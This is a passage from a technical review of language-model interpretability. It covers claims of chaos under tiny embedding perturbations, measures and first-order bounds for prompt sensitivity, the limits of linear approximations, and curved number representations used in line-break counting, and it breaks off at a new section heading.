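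Jaca and colleagues carried out the most detailed test for chaos. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 28 layers and 1,536-dimensional hidden states. Decoding was greedy, meaning that the highest-scoring token was always chosen, so repeating a prompt should give the same text. They added a random vector of fixed length r to the prompt's embeddings and compared the new run with the original. In most experiments r was 0.00035 or 0.0004, about as small as the precision of the arithmetic allowed.

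In about 90% of cases, the two runs produced identical tokens for some time. The distance between their hidden states stayed small and sometimes shrank, which gives a negative exponent over this stretch. Then one token differed, and the distance jumped and soon levelled off. Jaca and colleagues averaged distances over windows of 16 tokens and tried to fit an exponential curve to the growth, but the fits were generally poor. They conclude that the overall Lyapunov exponent can't be estimated robustly because tokens are discrete. Instead, they count the tokens before the first difference.

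They also looked for two other signs of chaos. The first was a pattern of near returns. A recurrence plot marks every pair of times when a trajectory is in nearly the same place, and they set the threshold so that 3% or 5% of pairs counted as close. In the first layer, the marks were mostly isolated. In the last layer, many formed short diagonal lines, which appear when two stretches of the trajectory stay close for a while and then separate. The Lorenz system, a classic chaotic model of atmospheric convection, also produces short diagonals.

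The second sign was the correlation dimension, which measures how quickly the share of pairs of points closer than ε grows with ε. Chaotic trajectories often settle on a fractal, a set whose dimension is not a whole number. Last-layer states had a much lower correlation dimension than random vectors, while first-layer states resembled random vectors except where tokens repeated. The value depended on the distance metric, so Jaca and colleagues treat it as an indicator of structure rather than the precise dimension of a fractal.

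Both results could reflect the text more than the dynamics that produced it. When a phrase recurs, the hidden states are likely to resemble the earlier ones for as long as the repetition lasts, which produces a short diagonal. Jaca and colleagues trace stripes and grids in some of their plots to lists and repeated templates. They found that the last-layer scaling broke down when the model sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.6. But greedy decoding also tends to produce more repetitive text, so this comparison does not separate the two explanations. A better control would be to run human-written text through the same model. The model did not generate those tokens, so short diagonals and a low dimension there could not be signs of chaotic generation.

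### What each part of a layer does to a perturbation

The same study measured how much each part of a layer stretches a small perturbation, and found qualitatively identical results when it repeated the analysis on Phi-4-mini-instruct.

The feed-forward part stretches perturbations in its most sensitive direction at every layer. It also stretches a typical random perturbation in all but the first few layers, most strongly near the end of the network.

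A perturbation to the vectors at different positions changes attention's output in two ways. First, the output is a weighted average of those vectors, so the perturbation passes through the average. Averaging cannot enlarge it beyond the stretching in the weight matrices. Second, the perturbation changes the attention weights themselves, which is a nonlinear effect. This nonlinear effect would disappear if attention always selected a single position, but the measured attention weights were well spread out. The largest stretching factor for the whole sequence exceeded 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

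Normalisation rescales a hidden state x before each of these parts. Ignoring learned scaling factors, it divides x by S, the typical size of its coordinates. It removes the component of a small perturbation that points along x and divides the rest by S. Jaca and colleagues' description of this as a contraction that limits the growth is correct when S is greater than 1, but when S is 0.1, normalisation multiplies the remaining perturbation by 10. Fernando and Guitchounts found that most coordinates are small in Llama's lowest layers, so normalisation may contribute to growth at the start of a network.

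The residual connection adds the original state to each part's output, so it carries the whole perturbation forward, including the component that normalisation removed.

When Jaca and colleagues followed a perturbation through complete layers, it grew rapidly in the first few, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last ones. Its size in the middle layers was proportional to its initial size r raised to the power 0.993, so doubling the initial perturbation almost exactly doubled the result. This is good evidence that a linear approximation works for perturbations of this size. The early growth does not continue, which is evidence against exponential growth with depth.

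### When a Lyapunov exponent means something

For the limit that defines a Lyapunov exponent to exist, the statistical properties of the steps usually have to stay the same over time, though the steps themselves can differ. The layers of a trained model do not meet this condition. Fernando and Guitchounts used a score that equals 1 for a symmetric Jacobian and about 0.016 for one whose main input and output directions are unrelated. In Llama, the score rose from 0.04 in an early layer to 0.70 near the end.

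The average growth rate over a few dozen layers can also have the opposite sign from the rate in the limit. For example, suppose a map takes (x, y) to (0.5x + 10y, 0.5y). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every perturbation eventually dies out, with an exponent of log 0.5, or −0.69 per step. But three steps turn (0, 1) into (7.5, 0.125), an average growth rate of +0.67 per step. Maps like this are called non-normal, and Fernando and Guitchounts found that the early layers of all three models are strongly non-normal. When they removed this property from Llama's Jacobians and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank of the product rose from 7.1 to 45.4. A positive average over 32 layers therefore describes only those layers and doesn't show whether the dynamics are chaotic.

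Generation suits the definition better, because the weights are the same at every step and a model can write thousands of tokens. But the definition also assumes an infinitesimal gap, which causes trouble here. Suppose that two runs differ only by a perturbation of the prompt's embeddings and choose the same tokens. At each layer, the gap at any position is at most some constant C times the largest gap at any position in the layer below, since attention weights always add up to 1. After 28 layers, the gap is at most C^28 times the original one. This may be a large number, but it is the same after ten tokens as after ten thousand. (The square-root growth that Jaca and colleagues measured concerns the total over all positions, not the gap at a single one.)

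As long as the tokens agree, the gap cannot keep growing exponentially with the length of the text. A recurrent network can multiply the gap at every step because it passes its state through the same function each time. But in a transformer, the only route from one step's final layer back to the next step's first layer is the chosen token. If the perturbation is small enough, greedy decoding chooses the same token as before, so none of the gap passes through this route. For any prompt without an exact tie between scores, the exponent over generation is therefore zero or negative by the standard definition. This agrees with the small and sometimes shrinking distances that Jaca and colleagues found before the first different token.

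### Chaos or near-ties?

The jump occurs because greedy decoding is discontinuous. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the two runs then continue from different text. This resembles the two-unit network, where starting states on either side of a line ended far apart even though the exponent was negative.

Jaca and colleagues also describe the jump as a perturbation crossing a threshold, but they regard it as evidence of chaos in a discrete system. Changing the perturbation size r could test the two interpretations. Under exponential growth, halving the perturbation delays divergence by a fixed number of tokens, log 2 divided by the exponent. With an exponent of 0.1 per token, the delay is about 7 tokens. If divergence simply occurs at the first sufficiently close tie, halving the perturbation should roughly double the time to divergence.

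Mabrok found that 5% of the gaps between GPT-2's two highest scores were below 0.041, which gives a rough idea of how long such a wait could be. At that rate, a perturbation that typically shifts the gap by 0.001 would change the chosen token about once in 1,600 tokens, and a perturbation half as large would do so about once in 3,300. These numbers are only illustrative, since Jaca and colleagues used a different model. Their values of r, between 0.0001 and 0.0005, cover too narrow a range to distinguish the two laws clearly, and they do not report how the waiting time depends on r.

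Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that the perturbation is an initial condition. It restricted attention to the most recent w tokens and varied w. When w was very small but greater than 1, the runs diverged almost at once. With intermediate values they never diverged, because the generated tokens were still identical when the perturbed prompt left the attention window. With large values, they diverged after a delay. In a chaotic system, a perturbation acts once and the dynamics amplify its remaining effect, but here the perturbed prompt has to remain available throughout, so it works more like a small permanent change to the system's update rule.

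A greedy model with a finite context has finitely many possible contexts, so once it drops old tokens to make room for new ones, it must eventually repeat itself. A stricter objection is that this rules out chaos, but any computer simulation of the Lorenz system must also eventually repeat, and people reasonably call that chaotic. The more important difference is that the gap between two simulated trajectories can start near the limit of numerical precision and grow through many sizes before it is as large as the system allows, whereas two texts either agree at a position or differ there by a whole token.

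### What each account predicts about rewording

None of these studies tests reworded prompts, but each account implies something about them.

| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Recovery in the middle layers | Differences between two wordings shrink in later layers, so most rewording has little effect |
| A few dominant directions | Two changes of equal size have different effects, depending on how far they lie along those directions |
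| Chaos during generation | Any rewording eventually leads to different text, and a smaller change delays this only slightly |
| Near-ties between tokens | Two texts separate where the highest scores are almost equal |

The prediction from near-ties is the easiest to check, because it requires scores from only one run. One would record the gap between the two highest scores at each position, reword the prompt, and see whether the generated texts first differ where the gap was small. To test recovery, one could compare the distance between two wordings of a prompt with the distance between unrelated prompts at every layer. The prediction about dominant directions leads to the first-order account of prompt sensitivity, which also uses derivatives.

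The chaos results are hard to apply to rewording because rewording changes the embeddings much more than the experiments did. Jaca and colleagues kept r small enough not to change the first token, since a larger perturbation would amount to comparing two unrelated prompts. Robinson and colleagues found changes in the neighbour counts for GPT-2's tokens "$" and "¢" at distances of 3.8 to 4.0, which indicates roughly how far apart tokens are there. These distances are about 10,000 times the perturbation in the chaos experiments, although the scale of the embeddings differs between models. Rewording also often changes the number of tokens, and then no single vector can be added to the old embeddings to get the new ones.

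Two chains of thought can also use different words from the second sentence onwards and still reach the same answer. Jaca and colleagues measured distances between responses to open-ended requests, such as a review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. Most concerns about prompt sensitivity are about whether the model still answers correctly, which a Lyapunov exponent does not measure.

### Do dynamical explanations need a manifold of tokens?

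Robinson and colleagues argue that their rejection of a token manifold undermines this whole approach. They write that most dynamical explanations of language models "derive their inferential power from assuming that the token subspace is a manifold", but none of the three works they cite supports this claim.

The first is about forecasting. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, gave a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters long series of numbers, written as text, and read the probabilities it assigned to the digits of the next number. One series came from the logistic map

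x(t+1) = 3.9 × x(t) × (1 − x(t))

with a little noise added to x before each step. The noise matters most where the map is steep. It has almost no effect near x = 0.5, while at x = 0.1 the map multiplies it by about 3. After 979 values, the model's distribution for the next one closely matched the true distribution. Across the series, its predictions also reflected how the spread varies with x. The error fell roughly as a power of the length of the series.

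In this work, the dynamical system generates the numbers that the language model predicts; it is not the model itself. Liu and colleagues use only prompts and output probabilities, so their results do not depend on the shape of the embedding table. They leave a theory of how the model makes its predictions to future work.

The second work, *Why Deep Learning Works* (Brahma, Wu and She, 2016), relies on manifolds of data rather than of tokens. It attributes part of the success of deep networks to the way higher layers flatten these manifolds. The paper predates the transformer.

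The third paper, Narayanan and Mitter's *Sample complexity of testing the manifold hypothesis*, is a forerunner of the general test by Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan. Narayanan and Mitter study how many samples one needs to find a manifold that fits data almost as well as possible, given limits on its dimension, volume and curvature. Their guarantee holds for every probability distribution in a ball of radius 1, so the data need not lie near a manifold. They advise caution about methods that rely on the manifold hypothesis if it is false for the data. Their paper is about statistics and does not treat neural networks as dynamical systems.

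Studies that treat language models as dynamical systems mostly depend on other assumptions. Using Jacobians or perturbed embeddings requires the network to be smooth on the whole activation space, which is claim (a). *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* makes a version of claim (c) about hidden states. Jaca and colleagues suggest in an appendix that the vocabulary occupies a low-dimensional manifold, because its correlation dimension is lower than that of random vectors. But none of their results about divergence depends on this, and they note that hidden states leave the set of token embeddings.

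Whether tokens lie on a manifold would matter for an explanation that treats a text as a smooth path through the embedding table or takes derivatives along the set of tokens. Even if they did, a Lyapunov exponent would not apply to a change of wording, because the gap between two tokens is never infinitesimal.

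## Explaining prompt sensitivity with a first-order approximation

A first-order approximation predicts how much a function changes by assuming that its gradient stays constant. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply this idea to two prompts with the same meaning. They multiply the size of the gradient at one prompt by the distance between the two prompts' hidden states, and use the result to explain why the outputs differ. The amount of prompt sensitivity one finds depends on how one measures it.

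### Measuring prompt sensitivity

The usual experiment asks a model the same questions using several templates that differ in wording or format but not in meaning. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed that formatting alone can produce large differences in accuracy. As *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) recounts, they recommended reporting the variation across plausible formats in evaluations.

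PromptSensiScore, which Zhuo and colleagues introduced in 2024, counts how often a change of template turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. For one question, it calculates

S = (pairs of templates where one answer is right and the other wrong) / (all pairs of templates)

and then averages S over all questions. Twelve templates form 66 pairs. If a model answers a question correctly in 9 templates and incorrectly in 3, then 27 pairs disagree and S is 0.41. The highest possible value with 12 templates is 0.55, when the answers split evenly. A model that is always wrong scores 0, while one that guesses independently among four options scores 0.375 on average. A high score can therefore reflect guessing.

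POSIX, another metric from 2024, measures the change in the likelihood of a response, so it also detects changes too small to alter the answer. Other researchers report the standard deviation of accuracy across templates. This measure can miss changes in individual answers, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

### Scoring and vague prompts

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The traditional method for multiple-choice benchmarks compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, without letting it write a reply. With this method, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model judged the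 written replies instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

Human annotators also checked Gemma-2's replies to 50 of these questions. For 43 of them, the reply was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. For the other seven (14%), correctness depended on the template, although the standard deviation of overall accuracy was tiny. On GPQA Diamond, a harder test, correctness depended on the template for 48% of questions. So scoring explains most of the variation in Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, but some individual answers depend on the template.

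Vague prompts also cause prompt sensitivity. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared minimal prompts with prompts that state the task and the permitted answers. On multiple-choice questions, the spread in accuracy across wordings averaged 20–30% for minimal prompts and 2–3% for explicit ones. With minimal prompts, the model often gave the answer tokens probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-31, so the scoring compared options that the model was very unlikely to write.

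Vague prompts affect a model's hidden states as well as its output. Pecher and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the correct answer from the hidden states at each layer. On multiple-choice questions, these classifiers were about 10% less accurate for minimal prompts than for explicit ones.

### Differences between models

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for changes that accuracy does not reveal. They mask words in a question and record the log odds v of the correct answer. The interaction between "green" and "hand", for example, is

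v(both words) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither)

An interaction measures the effect that words have only in combination, as in the idiom "green hand" for a beginner. Even when a small change to the prompt template left the answer the same, 60–80% of the important interactions reversed sign or changed at least twofold.

Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found that sensitivity was lower for larger models, models with supervised fine-tuning and prompts with worked examples. Mixture-of-experts models were generally more sensitive than dense ones, which use all their parameters for every input. Interactions among many words varied most, perhaps partly because each one combines many outputs. An interaction among four words combines 16 outputs, so if each output shifts independently by a typical amount s, the interaction shifts by about 4s.

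The effect of model size on prompt sensitivity is unsettled. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, studied word choice rather than templates. According to Liang's summary in *Prompt Lexical Sensitivity* (2026), they found that larger models were more sensitive to wording, and that models were more sensitive to rare words than to common ones.

### Deriving the bound

Liu and Chu work with a single next token y, usually the letter of the correct answer. Let f(h) be the log probability of y when the hidden state at the last position of some layer is h. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for the two prompts, let Δh = h₁ − h₀, and let g be the gradient of f at h₀. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

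f(h₁) − f(h₀) = g · Δh + remainder

where the remainder shrinks like the square of the length of Δh. The dot product equals ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between g and Δh. Since cos θ lies between −1 and 1, dropping the remainder gives

|f(h₁) − f(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖ (approximately)

Suppose g = (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5. If Δh = (3, −4), which has length 5, the predicted change is 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, equal to the bound. If Δh = (4, 3), the length and the bound are the same, but the predicted change is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. A small bound therefore limits the predicted change, but the predicted change can be zero even when the bound is large.

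In high dimensions, the bound is usually much larger than the predicted change. The hidden states of Llama3.2-3B have 3,072 dimensions. With a gradient of length 0.1 and a distance of 70, the bound is 7, but a displacement in a random direction would typically produce a predicted change of about 0.13. Rewording a prompt does not move its hidden states in random directions, so the angle between the gradient and the displacement has to be measured.

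The actual change can also exceed the "bound", because the gradient may grow between h₀ and h₁. Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens and h is a single number, the log odds of y. At h₀ = 5, the probability of y is 0.993 and the gradient is 0.0067. At h₁ = −5, the probability is 0.007. The distance is 10, so the formula gives 0.067, but the log probability falls by 5.0. The gradient at h₁ is 0.993, so the formula gives 9.9 for the same pair of prompts if we start from h₁. The formula therefore fails most badly when the model is confident with one wording and wrong with the other, which is the case that matters most to users.

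A strict bound would use the largest gradient anywhere on the line between the two states, because the total change is exactly the integral of the derivative along that line. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) use this identity for image encoders in *How Local Is Local Enough?*.

### Liu and Chu's experiments

Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT2, Qwen1.5 and Llama3.2 series. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and combined them with 12 templates by Zhuo and colleagues. They also used 500 open-ended instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

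In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of two templates grew from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers. The gradient was larger in early layers than in later ones, but the product of the distance and the gradient tended to rise. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push apart prompts with the same meaning. They contrast this with ResNet-101, an image classifier, in which images of the same class moved closer together through the first three of its four stages.

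They also tried seven ways of changing a prompt:

| Change | What it does |
|---|---|
| Early synonym | Replaces a word in the first half of the template, such as "helpful" with "useful" |
| Late synonym | Replaces a word in the second half, such as "correct" with "suitable" |
| Slight misalignment | Removes one word and adds another, which shifts the tokens between them |
| Strong misalignment | Moves the instruction about how to answer to the front |
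| Typing errors | Adds, drops, swaps or replaces letters in up to three words |
| Formatting errors | Changes spaces, capitals or punctuation in up to three places |
| Paraphrase | Replaces one to three words with equivalents chosen by a language model |

Strong misalignment moved the hidden states further than slight misalignment in every model. Typing errors usually moved them further than formatting errors, and paraphrases moved them least. Whether early or late synonyms had more effect depended on the model. Liu and Chu write in their main text that misalignment has more effect than synonyms, but they write the opposite in an appendix, for all cases, so their comparison of the two is unusable. They treat a larger distance as a greater risk of prompt sensitivity, although the direction of the change matters too.

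Liu and Chu also report that the bound, averaged over layers, correlates strongly with PromptSensiScore within each series of models. They give no correlation coefficient, and each series contains only two or three models. A model's uncertainty could produce the same pattern, because the gradient of log probability tends to be larger when the model gives y a low probability, and uncertain models change their answers more easily. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' confidence correlated with their stability across prompts.

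Finally, Liu and Chu measured how much of the variation in the correct answer's logit (its score before conversion into a probability) came from templates and how much from questions. Templates explained more of it in nearly all the models. This need not make the answers unstable, because a template that raises the scores of all four answer letters by 5 leaves their ranking unchanged.

The templates make such shifts likely. Four of the 12 end with "Answer:", five end with the last answer option, and three end with a request for a letter. A letter is a much more natural next token after "Answer:" than after the text of option D. The correct letter's probability could fall from 0.6 to 0.05 and still be the highest of the four. That is a change of 2.5 in log probability, about the average that Liu and Chu measured for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge. Some of the change they measured may therefore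 be an appropriate response to prompts with different natural continuations.

### Does the distance show that prompts move apart?

The comparison with ResNet uses two different measures. Liu and Chu scaled every ResNet vector to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 shows that they did not scale the language models' vectors this way. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that hidden states get much longer with depth in trained transformers, so they divide distances by this length.

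The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees are 10 apart. If their length grows to 140 and the angle shrinks to 29 degrees, they are 70 apart. But if the vectors are scaled to length 1 in both cases, the distance falls from 1.0 to 0.5, which would count as clustering by the ResNet measure.

The product of gradient and distance is less affected by this problem. After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state, so multiplying the state by 7 leaves the output almost unchanged and divides the gradient by 7. This may be why Liu and Chu found that, in some GPT2 and Pythia models, sudden drops in distance coincided with sudden rises in the gradient.

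To judge whether prompts cluster by meaning, we also have to compare them with prompts that differ in meaning. If two wordings of one question are 70 apart and two unrelated questions are 200 apart, the wordings still form a cluster. Liu and Chu cite a 2025 study by Wu and Varshney that found that language models do cluster inputs from the same task.

Some of the growth with depth reflects how attention works. Before the first layer, two templates that end in "Answer:" have the same vector at the last position in Llama, because both end in the same token and Llama encodes position inside its attention layers. The distance between the vectors is 0, so the bound is also 0, even though the outputs differ. Differences in wording reach the last position only through attention to earlier positions. In the early layers, the bound therefore leaves out most of the ways rewording affects the answer.

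### How far a linear approximation reaches

Liu and Chu justify dropping the remainder by arguing that prompts with the same meaning have nearby hidden states. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that these states move far apart, and they acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors. Similarity in meaning is also a poor guide to the size of the remainder, which depends on how fast the gradient changes between the two states.

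Szymkowiak and colleagues measured how far from an image a linear prediction stays accurate in image encoders. They moved away from the image in a fixed direction until the encoder's response differed from the prediction, in size or direction, by more than 10%. In random directions, this typically happened at 0.05 to 0.31 gray levels, where one gray level is the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image. In the direction of greatest sensitivity, it happened at a smaller distance. Language models may behave differently, but one could apply the same test along the line from h₀ to h₁.

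Jing and colleagues compared two sizes of random disturbance in Llama-2-7B. Disturbances of 0.01% of a hidden state's length grew relative to the hidden state in later layers, but disturbances of 1% shrank when injected in the middle and late layers. A linear response would scale both sizes by the same factor. Rounding may affect the smaller disturbances, because 16-bit arithmetic can change each number by up to 0.05%, and Jaca and colleagues found that rounding limited how small a disturbance they could measure. Jing and colleagues argue that the difference is not a numerical artefact, because the transition between the two patterns is gradual.

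Work on attribution patching offers a closer comparison with rewording. This method estimates what would happen if a component's activation for one prompt replaced its activation for another. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of the first-order estimate as

error = ½ Δhᵀ H Δh + smaller terms

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. They judge an estimate's reliability by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. A result near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the two-token example, the second-order term is 0.33 and the first-order estimate is 0.067, so the ratio is 5 and the test correctly flags the estimate. Adding the second-order term still gives a change of only 0.40 instead of 5.0.

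For such large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the line into short steps and recalculate the derivatives at each one. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. The errors can also be very uneven across components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) attributes 80% of the test error in GPT-2 to four components.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the last position's hidden state after the first layer in 50 steps along the line from its value for one prompt to its value for another. In Qwen2-0.5B, the output changed almost linearly for three pairs of similar prompts, such as sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". For three dissimilar pairs, it hardly changed at first, then jumped and levelled off. The result for similar prompts is encouraging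 for Liu and Chu's approach, since their prompts have similar meanings. But in larger Qwen2 models the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller, and for unrelated prompts the jump became sharper with model size.

When a function jumps between two flat stretches, its gradient on either stretch barely reflects the jump. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes such flat stretches, or plateaus, around the hidden states that models normally produce. In experiments by Jing and colleagues, by contrast, larger disturbances had proportionally less effect. So the gradient at h₀ may underestimate or overestimate the change.

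A first-order approximation can be much more accurate if it uses the gradient halfway between the two states. In the two-token example, the gradient at the midpoint is 0.5, which gives the correct change of 5.0. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) also uses midpoint gradients, in a first-order theory of what happens when part of a hidden state is copied from one prompt to another. At the last hidden state, the theory predicts the largest average change in the log odds between two answers that copying a single direction can produce. First-order approximations can therefore be useful near the output if the gradient is taken at a suitable point.

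### The steering check

Liu and Chu tested whether the distance between two prompts' hidden states causes the difference in output by setting that distance to zero. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from the other prompt. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73 three quarters of the way through. They found the same pattern in all 11 models.

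After the replacement, the bound at that layer is zero, but the outputs still differ. The replacement must have left some positions unchanged, because replacing the states at every position would have made the outputs identical. The unchanged positions can still carry information about the original wording to later layers. The remaining difference therefore comes from these positions, which the bound omits.

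Also, almost any mechanism would produce the reduction. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying the last position's state after the final layer transfers the whole effect of the other prompt, because the output depends only on that state. Replacing the state at a deeper layer leaves fewer layers in which attention can bring back information about the original wording. The replacement would work equally well if the difference came from a sharp jump, a rare token or a singularity.

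A more specific check would split Δh into a part parallel to the gradient and a part perpendicular to it, then copy each part separately. If the first-order account is correct, copying the parallel part should have nearly the same effect as copying the whole state, and copying the perpendicular part should have almost no effect. Using the midpoint gradient would make the test fairer.

### What has to be smooth

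The calculation requires f to be smooth along the line from h₀ to h₁. This is claim (a), that the network is a smooth function on activation space. Claim (a) does not require the token embeddings to lie on a manifold, so the irregular tokens that Robinson and colleagues found do not refute it. All 11 models are dense transformers, for which claim (a) holds. In a mixture-of-experts model, the line may cross a boundary where the choice of experts changes and the output jumps. Such jumps might contribute to the higher sensitivity that Qin and colleagues found in these models, although nobody seems to have isolated the effect of the jumps.

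The line may also pass through states that no prompt produces. Hidden states lie roughly on a sphere, and Janiak and colleagues argue that most such lines stay close to it because the space has so many dimensions. But the angle between the two states matters more than the number of dimensions. The line's midpoint lies inside the sphere by 3% of the radius when the angle is 29 degrees, and by 29% when it is 90 degrees. Even a point on the sphere may be far from any state that occurs in use.

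This limits what the path can explain, although the arithmetic still holds because the integral along any smooth path between the same endpoints gives the same total. A large gradient halfway along the line shows how the network would respond to a state there, but such a state may never occur. The gradient at h₀ can likewise point in directions in which hidden states never vary.

Even the endpoint of the line can be artificial, because putting h₁ at the last position while keeping the rest of the first prompt combines the second prompt's final state with the first prompt's context. The log probability for this combination generally differs from the second prompt's, as the steering results show.

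### Separating this account from singularities

A cleaner test would change a single word and work with its token embedding. GPT2-small is a good model for this because Liu and Chu studied it and Robinson and colleagues published a list of its irregular tokens. One could reuse the pair "The excuse was laughable" and "The excuse was ridiculous", where only "laughable" is irregular. The other embeddings stay the same, so the difference in output is exactly the integral of the derivative along the line between two rows of the embedding table.

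For many such pairs, one would record the actual change in log probability, the first-order prediction g · Δh, and whether either word is irregular. The prediction needs no more data than the bound and also gives the direction of the change. The pairs should also match in word frequency, given Liang's finding about rare words.

If the prediction is accurate and irregularity does not improve it, the first-order account would be enough to explain these changes. If irregular tokens produce larger changes and also have larger gradients, the two accounts would be compatible, since training may have made the network steeper around those tokens. If irregular tokens produce larger changes than other tokens with the same gradient and distance, the first-order account would be incomplete.

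In that last case, the cause could still be curvature in the network instead of a singularity in the set of tokens. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) detects confident errors by adding slight random noise to a prompt's embeddings and measuring how far the gradient with respect to the last block's weights turns. A similar measurement using the gradient with respect to the embeddings would show how quickly a linear prediction fails near each token. If irregular tokens still produced larger changes after allowing for this curvature and for the gradient along the whole line, the most likely explanation would be a calculation error, because in a smooth network the integral of the gradient along the line accounts for the entire change, leaving none to attribute to a singularity.

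## Curved number representations in a counting task and a comparison task

Some explanations of particular abilities, unlike first-order approximations, depend on claim (d), that one concept varies along a curve or surface in activation space. Numbers are convenient for testing (d) because nobody disputes their order and a model's answers are easy to check.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a model that counts characters by rotating one curve against another. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad et al., 2026) describes a model that also represents numbers on a curve but compares them along straight lines.

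### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts these line breaks. In their main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the unfinished last line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight are left, so Haiku predicts a line break.

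The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it must learn how long each token is, add up the lengths since the last line break, infer the permitted width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

To find the running count, Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters and averaged the hidden states after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variance. A linear function of the hidden state also explains 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a straight direction tracks the count too. The existence of the curve therefore does not show whether the model uses the curve or the straight direction.

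Several attention heads build the curve together. Each of the important heads in the first layer attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough estimate of the number of tokens so far in the line. The head multiplies this estimate by an average length of about four characters and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the heads switch from the line break to recent tokens at different points, so their sum is curved. Five heads in the first layer explain 93% of the variance in the count, and 11 heads in the first two layers explain 97%.

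### Why a curve holds more values than a line

A model can only tell two counts apart if their vectors differ by more than the noise. Suppose neighbouring counts have to be 1 unit apart. The more the curve can bend, the closer all 150 counts can stay to the centre:

| Shape | Dimensions | Greatest distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 74.5 |
| Circle | 2 | 23.9 |
| Curve that turns once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third | 6 | 11.1 |

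If a transformer represented counts along a single ray, they would be hard to tell apart, because normalisation discards vector length. Giving each count its own dimension would instead use 150 dimensions.

Because the curve bends, even distant counts can have related vectors. On the six-dimensional curve in the table, the cosine similarity between two counts falls from 1 to −0.44 when they are 31 apart, returns to zero at 50, and is −0.33 at 75. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and found it in Haiku's count vectors. They show that it arises whenever one compresses vectors that resemble only their neighbours into a few dimensions while preserving their similarities as well as possible.

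### Rotating one curve against another

The representations of line-break tokens lie on a second curve, which encodes the width of the line just ended. Haiku detects the approaching end of a line by comparing the two curves in an attention head. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier one, and attends most to the positions where the dot product of query and key is largest.

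Suppose that both curves are circles on which each character takes up 2.4 degrees. If the head rotates the count by an extra five characters, its score for count i and width w is

score = cos(2.4° × (w − i − 5))

The score is highest when exactly five characters are left, whatever the width. At width 50, it is 1 at count 45, 0.91 at count 35 and 0.5 at count 20. At width 100, it takes the same values at counts 95, 85 and 70. The peak is broad, but extra dimensions narrow it: on the six-dimensional curve, the score at count 35 drops from 0.91 to 0.63.

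This does not work with numbers on a straight line, because the dot product is then proportional to i × w. The value of i × w is 2,250 for count 45 and width 50, and 5,000 for count 50 and width 100, so no particular score indicates that five characters are left.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the count and width vectors are only weakly aligned in the residual stream, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one of these heads transforms them, the similarity is close to 1 for pairs where the count is slightly less than the width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer produces almost no pattern.

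Haiku uses several such heads with different offsets because one head can't separate all the relevant values. One head's output, for example, is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The sum of the heads' outputs does separate all the values, and it forms a curve in a plane that contains 92% of the variance.

### The final decision

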